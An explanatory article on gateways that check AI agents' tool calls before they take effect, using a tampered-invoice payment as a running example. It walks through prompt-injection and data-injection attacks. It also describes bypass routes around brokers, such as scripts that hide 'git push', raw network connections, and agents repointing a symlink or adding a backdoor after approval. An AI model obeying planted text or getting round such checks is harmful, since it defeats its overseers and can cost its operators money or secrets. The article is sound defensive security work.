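# Gateways between AI agents and external tools: what can be checked before an action takes effect

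## What stands between an AI agent and the effects of its tools?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file, sending email, changing a database record or moving money, and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces text, and a chain of other programs turns some of that text into an *effect*, which is a change or disclosure that outsiders can observe, such as a sent email or a payment. A *gateway* is any component that an action must pass before it takes effect and that can refuse it.

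Companies want gateways because agents read material that strangers wrote. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists incidents in which attackers used planted text to get into private code repositories and exploited web-browsing agents to reach people's bank accounts.

Suppose a company's accounts clerk asks its AI agent to pay a supplier's €480 invoice and email the supplier a confirmation. The company has paid this supplier before and has its bank account on record. An attacker has tampered with the invoice file, adding an instruction in the small print on the second page that says the supplier has changed banks and payment should go to a new account, which is the attacker's. The correct outcome is €480 in the supplier's account and one email. If the agent pays the attacker instead, the company's logs will show the same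 amount, reference and email, and only the account number will differ.

### From proposal to effect

The payment passes through several programs on its way to the bank:

1. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, puts the clerk's request, the company's standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text and runs the model on it.
2. The model outputs a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. This one asks for the invoice file. The harness fetches the file, adds its contents to the text, planted instruction included, and runs the model again.
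3. The model outputs another tool call, this time for a payment, with an account number, an amount and a reference.
4. The harness sends the call to a *tool server*, a program that offers the bank's functions in a form agents can use.
5. The tool server rewrites the call in the bank's own format, attaches an access token and sends it over the network.
6. The bank, here the *receiving service*, checks the token and books the transfer.

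Until the bank books the transfer, the company can block the payment at any point where it controls the software. After that, it can only try to repair the damage.

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, as Granados (2026) recounts in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, a server publishes a name, a description and a schema of expected arguments for each tool. The harness then sends a short message to run one. Shortened a little, the payment would look like this:

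```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "make_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "account": "(the attacker's account number)",
      "amount": "480.00",
      "currency": "EUR",
      "reference": "Invoice 2291"
    }
  }
}
```

The message deliberately leaves out the clerk's request and the invoice. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out a design in which the full conversation stays with the application that runs the model, and servers receive only the context they need. This is good for privacy, since a calendar server doesn't need to read the company's invoices. But it also means that a check further along the path receives a well-formed payment of €480 with nothing in the message to compare the account number with, so the check needs information from another source.

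Some gateways check only part of a message. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol puts a copy of the tool's name in the header of the web request, so that gateways can authorise calls without opening the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway that reads only the tool name in the header can detect a payment request but cannot check the recipient.

The protocol's designers expect the application around the model to enforce security policy and obtain consent. They recommend, but do not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and they leave the manner of asking to whoever builds the application. They also recommend that when a tool reports an error, the harness pass the error to the model so that it can adjust the arguments and retry. A gateway's refusal may well reach the model in the same way. An agent that is refused a payment of €480 may next propose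 two payments of €240, or try a different tool.

An access token is a string of characters that an authorisation service issues and a program presents with each request in place of a password. It usually has an expiry date and a *scope*, meaning the kinds of operation it permits. Anyone who holds a bearer token, the common type, can use it. The bank can establish from the token that it is genuine and covers payments, but not where the account number came from.

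### Effects that nobody can undo

An agent that drafts an email or schedules a payment for Friday has changed something, but a person can still delete the draft or cancel the payment. A sent email stays in the recipient's mailbox. A transfer that has reached another bank can be recovered only if people there cooperate and the money is still in the account.

Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that revoking a credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. Only the service executing the request can still prevent its effect. Revocation also cannot recall information that a recipient already has. A gateway is therefore most useful just before an irreversible effect, and an easy improvement is to make such effects reversible, for instance by queueing a payment for a few hours.

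Reading can also do harm. Kim and colleagues separate *retrieval* tools, which collect information, from *execution* tools, which change something. The distinction is less clear for a gateway, because reading the invoice exposes the model to the planted instruction, and a web search can disclose company data in its search terms, which nobody can undo.

MCP lets a tool's author attach hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. A tool without hints counts as the worst case on all four. None of the hints covers reversibility. MCP contrasts "destructive" with "additive", and a payment adds an entry to a ledger, so an honest author could mark the payment tool as non-destructive. A dishonest author can choose any label, and the maintainers at Model Context Protocol (2026) concede in a post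 on these hints that a server labelled read-only can still delete your files.

### Why instructions to the model are not a security boundary

Adding a sentence to the agent's standing instructions that forbids taking bank details from a document is easy and worthwhile, but the company should not rely on it. The standing instructions, the clerk's request and the invoice all reach the model as text, and all of them affect its output. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in material that the agent will read, to make the agent follow them. The maintainers at Model Context Protocol state that language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell the user's from an attacker's. The invoice is only one place to plant instructions. Kim and colleagues also describe attacks through the names and descriptions of tools, which the harness gives the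 model before any work begins.

Developers can train a model to favour the company's instructions over text in documents, which presumably lowers the share of attacks that succeed. But the attacker chooses the wording, may be able to try variants against the same model in private, and needs only one success. Nobody can inspect the model's parameters and show that every possible wording will fail.

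The attack can also work without any instruction. Kim and colleagues list *malicious data injection* separately from prompt injection, and their examples include attacker-supplied values for financial parameters. Suppose the attacker replaces the account number in the invoice's payment box. Even a model that perfectly resisted planted instructions would pay that account, because the number appears where an account number belongs. Better training against planted instructions would not prevent this, but checking the number against the company's own record of the supplier would.

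### The reference monitor

A similar problem arose in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that some of them would run hostile programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report, recommended defending the computer with a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. An AI agent is usually not hostile, but a stranger can influence what it does by getting text in front of it, so it makes sense for the gateway to check its tool calls just as strictly.

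Anderson set three requirements for such a mechanism. First, it must be tamper-proof. If the rule that limits payments sits in a settings file that the agent can edit, the planted text can include an instruction to edit the file first. Second, it must run every time. If the payment tool passes through a check, but the agent also has a command line and a copy of the bank token, the agent can bypass the check by sending the same request directly to the bank. Third, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A routine that looks up the supplier and compares two account numbers can meet this requirement, but a second language model that judges the payment cannot, even if its judgements are good on average.

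Anderson's example of failure was an operating system called GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the supervisor program, which handled input and output for users, mostly ran with that confinement turned off. Calling the supervisor part of the monitor would not have fixed the design, because the supervisor and its supporting software ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. A large agent harness that runs plug-ins, holds the company's credentials and also does the checking has much the same defect.

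A reference monitor enforces only the rules on its list. If the list allows the agent to pay up to €1,000 to anyone, the monitor is working correctly when it allows a €480 payment to an attacker.

### Complete mediation and least privilege

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles for both the list of permissions and the checks against it. One principle, *complete mediation*, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, whatever route the request takes. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that its designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

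The agent could get the invoice paid in several ways. It might use the payment tool, the command line, or a browser window in which the clerk is still logged in to the bank. It might also email a colleague in accounts and ask them to make the transfer. That request would not go through any payment check on the agent's side, because the software treats it like any other email.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to deny access unless it is explicitly permitted. A company that pays only accounts on an approved list will sometimes refuse a legitimate payment, but somebody will complain within a day or two. If it instead blocks only accounts known to be fraudulent, it can pay a fraudulent account that isn't on the list, and it may not notice.

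*Least privilege* means that every program runs with only the privileges its job requires. Here, the agent would be allowed only to read one file, pay one supplier €480 once, and send one email to one address. Zhou and Zhang call such a delegated part of a person's authority, with its conditions, a *grant*. They distinguish a grant from the availability of a tool. An available tool can allow much more than the grant covers, as with the payment tool in the example, which accepts any account and any amount.

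Agents add a complication that conventional programs mostly lack, because an agent picks its own plan and different plans need different privileges. The agent could extract the text of the invoice on the company's machine, or it could upload the file to an outside text-recognition service. Either way the bill gets paid, but the upload also discloses the invoice to another firm. A system that works out the least privilege for the upload plan will conclude that the disclosure is necessary, which is true of the plan and false of the task. Zhou and Zhang would therefore have the agent look first for an adequate plan π whose required permissions A(π) lie within the permissions G that it already has:

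A(π) ⊆ G

Only if the search finds no such plan should the agent ask for more, accept a reduced result or seek clarification.

### The confused deputy

A check can cover every route and still miss an attack if it only tests whether the program making the request has permission to make it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records this way. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated users' code, had permission to write files in its home directory to store usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

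The compiler acted with both the user's authority and its own, and it could not indicate which one a given request relied on. The invoice agent is in the same position. Its authority to pay comes from the company, but the account number comes from whoever edited the file. The tool call combines the two, and the bank receives a valid token and a valid account number.

Hardy considered the obvious patches, such as having the compiler check for sensitive file names, and found that they would block legitimate requests or miss other sensitive files. He preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a thing and authorise its use, so a program cannot use its authority over one file to write to another. For the invoice, the nearest equivalent is a payment tool that accepts no account numbers. The agent names a supplier in the company's register, and the tool takes the account number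 from there. The agent then cannot pay the planted account unless it can also edit the register.

Zhou and Zhang take a different approach but reach a compatible rule: information may guide a decision without having the authority to change what is permitted. The invoice may supply the amount and the reference number, but a new payee needs the consent of someone entitled to add one.

### Deciding and enforcing

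A gateway has to decide whether to allow an action and then enforce that decision, and engineers often give these jobs to separate components. The *policy decision point* holds the rules, looks up the supplier and approves or refuses the payment. The *policy enforcement point* sits in the path of the payment and forwards it only if it has been approved. The rules may change every week and draw on registers, budgets and approvals, but the enforcement point should stay small, for the reason Anderson gave. One decision point can also serve several enforcement points, such as one in front of the tool server and one on the network.

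Separating the decision point from the enforcement point creates new ways to fail. If the decision point is down, the enforcement point has to *fail closed*, meaning it refuses requests. Otherwise an attacker could get requests through by causing an outage. The payment or its target can also change after the check and before the bank carries it out, an interval called the *check-to-use gap*. For example, the decision point could approve a payment to the supplier's account, but the request sent to the bank could name a different one.

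A subtler failure occurs when the decision loses content on its way to the component that enforces it. Zhou and Zhang give the case of a policy that lets an agent send one particular summary to one particular recipient. The system turns this into a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly and has no idea that any other limits exist. With the invoice, the decision might be "€480, to this supplier, once", and the resulting token might mean "may make payments". They write the condition for a faithful translation as

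α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives the effects those controls let through, α restates those effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. With the broad token, the left-hand set includes a payment to the attacker's account, which the policy does not permit.

### Measuring a defence, and places to put it

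AgentDojo is a public benchmark for agents that face prompt injection. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated settings, such as a bank account, and plants instructions in the data that its tools return. *Attack success rate* is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, which in the invoice example is to get the €480 into the wrong account. *Benign utility* is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. It is easy to score well on either measure alone. A gateway that refuses every payment has an attack success rate of zero, but it also stops the supplier from being paid. A less strict gateway will still lose some utility, because suppliers occasionally change banks and it will block some legitimate payments to their new accounts.

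A low attack success rate also depends on which attacks the testers tried. Anderson made this point about the "tiger teams" that tested the computers of his day by trying to break into them. They could find flaws this way, but a failed attempt did not show whether the system was secure.

The company could stop the payment to the attacker's account at any of six points, and the information available to a check varies considerably among them.

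| Position | What is visible there |
|---|---|
| Local broker, on the agent's own machine | The complete tool call, and possibly the clerk's request |
| Tool gateway, in front of the tool server or the bank's interface | The tool's name and arguments, including the account number |
| Credential broker, which holds the bank token for the agent | The request that needs the token, and its destination |
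| Operating system and network boundary | Programs, files and network destinations, often without the content |
| Payment gateway, a checkpoint for payments only | Payee, amount and the authorisation for this payment |
| Receiving service, the bank | The final payment order and the account's history |

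## What can a broker on the agent's own machine check?

A local broker can usually read the clerk's request and the invoice as well as the tool call, so it can check an account number against more information than any gateway further along can. But the broker runs on the same machine as the agent, and an agent that can execute code may be able to tamper with it or bypass it.

### A hook or a separate process

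The simplest local broker is a *hook*, a function that the harness calls at a fixed point, for example just before it runs a tool. The harness passes the proposed call to the hook and waits for a response. A hook takes little code to install and can read anything the harness has in memory.

A more demanding design puts the broker in a separate process and gives only that process the means to run tools. OpenParallax's *Structural Isolation* describes one such system, in which the agent process runs the model session but has no shell, no file-writing code and no web client for tools. It can only send proposals to an engine process, which evaluates them and runs those that pass.

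The separation matters as soon as the agent can run code. Suppose the clerk's agent has a command-line tool whose commands run under the same user account as the harness. Text planted in the invoice could then get the agent to edit the hook's rule file or restart the harness without the hook, so the broker would not be tamper-proof. Runtime Guard, a security vendor, quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying that the policy engine in Microsoft's toolkit runs in the same process as the agents. Posta, in *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, treats the inside of the agent as an untrusted place for checks. Both have products to promote, but the argument applies to any checker that shares a process with what it checks.

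A separate process helps only if the agent's own process has neither the bank token nor a network connection with which to bypass it.

### Where a hook can fire

Microsoft (2026) announced an open specification for such hooks in June. The *Agent Control Specification* defines eight points at which a harness requests a decision: before a session starts, when input arrives, before and after each model run, before and after each tool call, before the final answer goes out, and before the session closes. For the invoice, a check after the file-reading tool runs can examine the text before the model receives it, and a check before the payment tool runs can examine the account number.

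At each point the harness sends a *snapshot*, a structured record of the situation. According to Microsoft, it can include the user's roles, earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of data read so far and the state of approvals. The policy engine returns one of five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate to an approver, or transform, which replaces the material with an altered version, such as redacted text. An error during evaluation counts as a denial.

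The engine stores nothing between calls. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, a guide for programmers, makes the harness responsible for tracking where data came from, sending that history with each call, and carrying out the verdict. If the harness leaves the invoice out of the snapshot, the engine returns the same verdict it would for an agent that had never read the invoice.

A configuration mistake can also make the hook ineffective. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the policy evaluator in the wider toolkit refuses actions when it hits an error but allows every action if no rules have been loaded. If a developer installs it and forgets the rule files, the dashboard lists the agent as governed even though no rule is in force.

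### Four kinds of rule

Rules for tool calls range from a list of tool names to conditions on where a particular value came from. The table gives an example of each kind of rule for the €480 payment and shows its verdict when the call contains the attacker's account number.

| Kind of rule | Rule for the invoice agent | Verdict on the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | Use only the tools for reading files, making payments and sending email | Allow |
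| Arguments | Pay at most €500, in euros | Allow |
| History of calls | Pay only after reading an invoice, and only once per reference | Allow |
| Origin of a value | Pay only an account number that appears in the clerk's request or the supplier register | Deny |

A list of tool names can stop the agent from using tools it doesn't need, such as one that deletes files. It can't stop this attack, because the legitimate payment needs the same tool. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that a tool registered under an unexpected name can get past rules that match on names, and recommends blocking any tool that the rules don't explicitly allow.

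Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests conditions on each proposed call, including its arguments. The condition in the table caps the loss at €500 but doesn't check the recipient. A better one would require the account number to match the supplier's number on record, which would catch the changed bank account. Argument rules are enough when somebody knows the permitted values in advance, but they are awkward when the values vary from task to task. If the clerk types in a new supplier's account, a fixed list blocks a payment that the clerk plainly asked for.

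AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), ties each rule to an event, such as a proposed transfer, and specifies conditions to test and a response if they hold. Other systems examine earlier calls. Zhou and Zhang describe VIGIL as checking the order of events and the flow of values between them. Such rules can catch harmful combinations of permitted steps, such as reading the customer list and then posting it in a public channel. In April 2026, Microsoft still listed this kind of check as planned work.

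The invoice attack passes the history rule because the sequence of calls is the same as for an honest payment. A stricter rule would refuse any payment once the agent has read a document from outside the company. This would stop the attack, but it would also block legitimate payments to suppliers whose invoices the agent has read.

The rule on origin avoids this by checking only the account number. But if the attacker is also an approved supplier, their account is in the register and the payment passes. The rule also doesn't cover the amount, which has to come from the invoice, so the €500 cap is still useful.

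### How FORGE decides

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a broker that can enforce all four kinds of rule. FORGE records the agent's work as an *event graph*. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow from one event to a later one means the first may have influenced the second. In the invoice case, arrows lead from the clerk's request to the call that reads the file, then to the invoice text, and then to the proposed payment.

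FORGE can't inspect the model to see which parts of the conversation affected a given output, so it treats every output as dependent on every message the model received. Once the agent has read the invoice, all its later calls count as influenced by untrusted text. Palumbo and colleagues accept the unnecessary dependencies this creates because they can only make the broker stricter, whereas a missing dependency would mean the broker applied its rules to an incomplete history.

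The rules are in Datalog, a language from database research in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Adapted to the invoice, FORGE's rule for destinations would look roughly like this:

```
Tainted(e)  :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)  :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).

Anchored(v) :- ClerkRequest(q), Contains(q, v).
Anchored(v) :- SupplierRegister(v).

Deny(a)     :- Payment(a), Tainted(a),
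               Account(a, v), not Anchored(v).
```

The second line is recursive, so taint spreads along any number of arrows. The payment is tainted because it depends on the invoice. The attacker's number is in neither the clerk's request nor the register, so the engine derives a denial. With the supplier's real number, the payment is still tainted, but the engine derives no denial because the number is in the register. FORGE also needs a rule for calls with an empty account field, since a test of every destination passes when there are no destinations.

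When the agent proposes the payment, the following happens:

1. A wrapper around the harness's tool-running function suspends the call.
2. The policy engine waits until its copy of the event graph includes everything that led to the call.
3. It gathers the facts about the call, its history and the identity of the user, whose credential it verifies itself.
4. It derives every conclusion that follows from the facts and the rules. Datalog guarantees that this process ends and has only one result.
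5. If `Deny` is among the conclusions, FORGE blocks the call, even if `Allow` is there too. If only `Allow` is there, the wrapper releases the call to the payment tool. If neither is, a default set by the operator applies.
6. After a denial, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

Palumbo and colleagues can guarantee that no action runs if the rules derive a denial for it, provided that every relevant action passes through a wrapper and the recorded facts are correct. As with any reference monitor, the guarantee covers only the rules as written.

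### What the tests found

Palumbo and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, using an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They ran each configuration five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In every run in the table, the harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is a simple prompting defence. The tool filter also limits the agent to a list of tools that a language model draws up from the user's request. FIDES, an earlier system by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), supplies rules that block consequential actions once untrusted text is in the conversation, much like the blunt history rule above.

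| Added protection | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with FIDES rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with origin rules | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The two FORGE configurations stop nearly the same share of attacks, but the agent completes almost twice as many ordinary tasks when the rules apply to individual values. The origin rules still lower utility by 21 percentage points. For example, if a user asked the agent to pay a bill from a new creditor, the rule would block the account number because the bill is its only source.

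AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful as soon as the agent attempts the harmful call. If the attempts that FORGE blocked are not counted as successes, the success rate under origin rules falls to 0.2%. The remaining successes involve the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

The attack came ready-made with AgentDojo and was not designed against FORGE. Rewording the planted text probably wouldn't help an attacker much, because the rule doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is. An attacker would do better to look for a harmful action that the rules permit.

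In a smaller test, an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document containing planted instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a prompt forbidding leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With each of three sets of FORGE rules, it never sent them and always completed the ordinary version of the task. The prompt's complete failure is probably specific to that attack and model. Microsoft reports a 26.67% violation rate for prompt-only rules in an internal test with 45 adversarial and 15 ordinary requests.

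Refusals do not necessarily reduce the number of completed tasks. τ²-Bench simulates customer service at an airline and a retailer, with company policies that the agent must follow. Palumbo and colleagues ran it with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each with the policy in the prompt, and enforced a Datalog version of the policy in half the runs. With enforcement, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. An agent that tries to cancel an ineligible booking gets an explanation and can correct itself. Results on the airline tasks varied by model, with GPT-5.2 rising from 63.0% to 77.5% and Gemini falling from 82.5% to 81.0%.

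FORGE also worked in a system of five GPT-4.1 agents that assess the effects of medicines. Over 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 database queries that lacked the required approval. With FORGE, they made none and still reached the right answer in all 15 trials.

The checks are fast. With 32 airline agents running at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond. Retries after a refusal take much longer because the model has to run again each time. In the merger-plans test, the average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to as much as 11.1 seconds.

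### Tracking values through an interpreter

FORGE's origin rule checks whether the account number appears in trusted places. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead follows each value from its source to its use. One model reads only the clerk's request and writes a short program to read the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the values from the invoice. An interpreter runs the program and records the sources of every value. When it reaches the payment, it can tell that the account number came from the invoice and apply a rule based on that source.

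The planted instruction can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the instruction. It can still change the account number, so the company needs a rule about payees here too. CaMeL also requires a different kind of harness, while FORGE wraps an existing one. As of May 2026, Sophos, a security company, could not name a mainstream agent harness that had adopted CaMeL's approach.

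### When the facts are uncertain

Judging whether a message reveals confidential plans or an invoice looks altered usually requires a classifier, which is sometimes wrong. FORGE can call a language model from inside a rule. Palumbo and colleagues used this to let a personal assistant share its user's free times with the user's manager without mentioning medical appointments. They say it is an open problem how often such a check fails under attack.

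Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, let the facts have probabilities. Their monitor works in a cycle:

1. It intercepts a proposed tool call *t* and suspends it.
2. It projects the next state, s′ = Δ(s, t), meaning the state that the system would be in if the call ran from the current state *s*.
3. It calculates an upper bound on the probability that this next state violates the policy.
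4. If the bound exceeds a threshold τ, the monitor blocks the call, discards the projected state and tells the agent why. Otherwise it runs the tool and commits the projected state as the current one.

Suppose a classifier gives a 45% chance that one message mentions a secret project and a 25% chance that another does, and the agent wants to send text based on both to an outside service. A check that applies a 50% threshold to each message separately lets the call through. But the probability that at least one message mentions the project could be anywhere from 45% to 70%, depending on how much the two possibilities overlap. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume nothing about the overlap unless the operator has information about it. Without that information, their monitor uses the worst case, 70%, and blocks the call if its threshold τ is 50%.

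For longer histories, the exact worst case takes too long to compute. They use a faster approximation R′(a) that can overstate the risk R(a) of an action but never understate it:

R(a) ≤ R′(a) ≤ τ

Any action that passes the approximate test would also pass the exact one, but the approximation makes the monitor block some harmless actions. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report that the monitor balances security and utility better than earlier methods on benchmarks that include agents working at a command line.

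The bound limits the risk of each action separately, so violations can still add up. With τ at 1%, the monitor could allow ten thousand actions with a risk just under 1% each, and about a hundred of them might be violations. The bound also depends on the detectors' error rates, which an engineer estimates by testing each detector on labelled examples and taking the upper end of a confidence interval. At 95% confidence, a detector that makes no mistakes in 100 trials gets an error rate of about 3%.

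Solko-Breslin and colleagues then assume that attackers can't make the detector fail more often than that, and leave it to others to test this assumption. It might hold for a detector that receives only the company's own documents, but it is a poor assumption for the tampered invoice, because the attacker controls the document the detector has to judge.

### Who writes the rules

An engineer can write FORGE's rules by hand, or a language model can translate them from a policy in ordinary English. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may leave out a clause, add a rule the policy doesn't support, or misstate a condition. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement, but they give no error rate when they describe the translation step. With the invoice, a model could turn "pay only known suppliers" into a test of the supplier's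 name, which would leave the account number unchecked.

In FORGE's customer-service test, both company policies allow the agent only one tool call at a time, but the Datalog version omits that rule. Agents under FORGE made several calls at once in 34.0% of the airline turns that involved tools. The benchmark didn't score this, so the omission didn't affect the results. Another airline rule requires the customer's confirmation before a booking, but accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even one about a different reservation.

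The tool filter on AgentDojo, in which a model lists the tools it needs for a task, gives some indirect evidence about rules that a model writes for each task. The filter lowered benign utility by about ten percentage points, presumably in part because the model left necessary tools off the list, and 3.1% of attacks still succeeded.

Conseca, by Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), has a model write a more detailed policy for each task. The model uses only context that the operator has designated as trusted, so the invoice can't influence the rules, though the model can still misunderstand the clerk. A related danger is that an agent widens its own permissions as it works. Progent addresses this by requiring approval for any expansion of the policy, according to Zhou and Zhang.

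### Effects without a tool call

All these brokers check the calls that an agent declares. If the agent has a command line, one declared call can have any number of effects. When the agent calls `python reconcile.py`, the broker sees only the name of a file. The program in that file might send a payment order to the bank, bypassing the payment tool and its rules. The broker could read the file first, but predicting what an arbitrary program will do is unreliable, and the program may download more code while it runs.

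FORGE narrows the gap by wrapping two common Python libraries for web requests as well as the harness's tool functions. If a tool's code contacts the bank through one of those libraries, the request goes through the same check. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses code that opens a raw network connection. It presumably also misses a script that runs as a new process, because the wrappers exist only in the process that loaded them.

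Palumbo and colleagues' own case study of a coding agent, Copilot Chat in the editor VS Code, has a similar weakness. The rules forbid the agent to publish code until security scanners have passed every recent edit, and they treat a command as publishing code if it contains `git push`. An agent could write that command into a file called `release.sh` and run the file, and the call that runs it would not contain `git push`. The paper's conclusion that prompt injection cannot bypass these rules therefore seems too strong.

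An invoice agent doesn't need a command line, so the easiest remedy is not to give it one. A coding agent does need one, so its operator also needs checks in the operating system and on the network. These checks can detect a script's file accesses and connections even if the agent never declared them.

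## How can an approval be tied to the exact action carried out?

Some actions matter enough that a company wants a person to approve each one. Suppose the clerk's agent proposes to pay €480 to the supplier's account on record. The broker holds the call and asks the clerk, who checks the details and clicks "approve". The broker then records only that the agent may make a payment. Following the planted text, the agent uses that approval to submit a €480 payment to the attacker's account instead.

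Like any other check, an approval has a check-to-use gap, during which the action or its target can change. The gap is often long because a person may take minutes or hours to answer.

Even when the arguments stay the same, the target they name can change after approval. Commey (2026) found this flaw in an early version of Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), the broker for coding agents described in *Names Are Not Objects*. An agent requested permission to read `cert.txt`, a symbolic link (a file that only points to another file). The link pointed to a harmless test certificate, and the reviewer approved the request. The agent then used a script to point the link at a file of passwords and presented the approval. The approval still matched because the request still named `cert.txt`.

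The state of the world can also change after the agent makes its request. In another flaw that Commey found in ZTAC, an agent requested approval to commit a typo correction to a project's history. After the reviewer approved, the agent added a backdoor to the changes waiting to be committed, so the same command now committed the backdoor as well. A colleague might also pay the invoice by hand while the agent's request waits for an answer.

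Some software has acted before the user answered the approval request. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let versions before 1.0.111 run a project's code before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust the project. A more precise approval would not have helped, since the code could run without one.

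### Building a bound approval

The remedy is to have the person approve a complete description of one action, and to compare that description with the action just before it takes effect. For the €480 payment, the broker could work like this:

1. It resolves names to objects. It looks up the supplier in the register, takes the account number from there, and reads the invoice file.
2. It writes the action in a *canonical form*, a fixed layout in which the same action always produces the same text. Otherwise `480.0` and `480.00` would look like different payments.
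3. It shows the contents of that form to the clerk.
4. If the clerk approves, it computes a *hash* of the form, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the text changes. Finding two texts with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.
5. It signs the hash together with an expiry time and a single-use number, using a key that the agent cannot reach.
6. When the agent asks for the payment to go ahead, the broker looks everything up again, rebuilds the form and compares the hashes. It also checks the signature, the expiry time and whether anyone has already used the number.

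The canonical form might look like this, with the fields in alphabetical order:

```json
{
  "agent": "invoice-agent-1",
  "amount_cents": 48000,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "from_account": "(the company's account)",
  "invoice_hash": "(hash of the invoice file)",
  "invoice_status": "unpaid",
  "operation": "make_payment",
  "payee": "(the supplier's entry in the register)",
  "reference": "Invoice 2291",
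  "to_account": "(the account number on record)"
}
```

If x is the approved action, H the hash function, e the expiry time and n the single-use number, the approval is

A = Sign(H(canon(x)), e, n)

At execution, the broker builds a new description x′ from what it finds at that moment. It proceeds only if H(canon(x′)) equals the signed hash, A has not expired, and n has not been used. Changing any field changes the hash. The table shows which part of the approval detects each change.

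| Change after the clerk approves | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The agent raises the amount to €4,800 | `amount_cents` |
| The agent puts the attacker's account in the call | `to_account` |
| An attacker edits the supplier's entry in the register | `to_account`, when the broker looks it up again |
| Someone replaces the invoice file | `invoice_hash` |
| A colleague pays the invoice first | `invoice_status` |
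| A different agent presents the approval | `agent` |
| The agent presents the approval twice | Single-use number |
| The agent keeps the approval until next month | Expiry time |

The fresh look-up in the last step is easy to leave out. If the broker recorded only the supplier's name and fetched the account number when paying, it would not detect an edit to the register. Comparing the stored form with a copy of itself would never reveal a difference.

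The signature matters when the approval is sent to another component, such as a credential broker or a payment gateway. A broker that both records the approval and carries out the action can keep the record in a store that the agent cannot write to, as ZTAC does. Each ZTAC approval expires after ten minutes and can be used only once, for one exact request in one agent session.

### Checking the object in hand

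Comparing again at execution shortens the gap between the last comparison and the effect, but does not close it. ZTAC closes it for file reads. When its broker evaluates a request, it records the file's *inode number*, which the file system uses to identify the file regardless of its name. To read the file, the broker follows the path one folder at a time, refuses any symbolic link, and compares the opened file's inode number with the recorded one. It then reads from that same open file, so renaming or swapping files after the comparison does not change which file it reads.

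Writing is harder, because comparing the file and replacing it are separate operations, and the file could change between them. ZTAC handles one request at a time and doesn't let the programs it starts create other processes, so nothing the agent launched should be running in that gap. The developer's own editor might be running then, and Commey acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover this case.

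Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks. A tool allowlist combined with a command sandbox, modelled on those of deployed coding agents, failed to stop 56 of them, and ZTAC failed to stop 2. Both of those hid a secret in traffic to a permitted destination. Six of the 74 attacks targeted approvals, and none succeeded. Commey then removed the binding to the file and the repository's state but kept the comparison of the request's fields. Two of the six attacks, the repointed link and the added backdoor, then succeeded. Comparing the fields is therefore worth doing, but it misses changes to the file or repository that the request names.

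In tests on one small Python project, ZTAC added about 4 milliseconds to a simple request. It completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows, partly because builds often need to start other processes. Approvals for merging branches lack the guarantee that ordinary commits have, because ZTAC does not record everything that a merge depends on.

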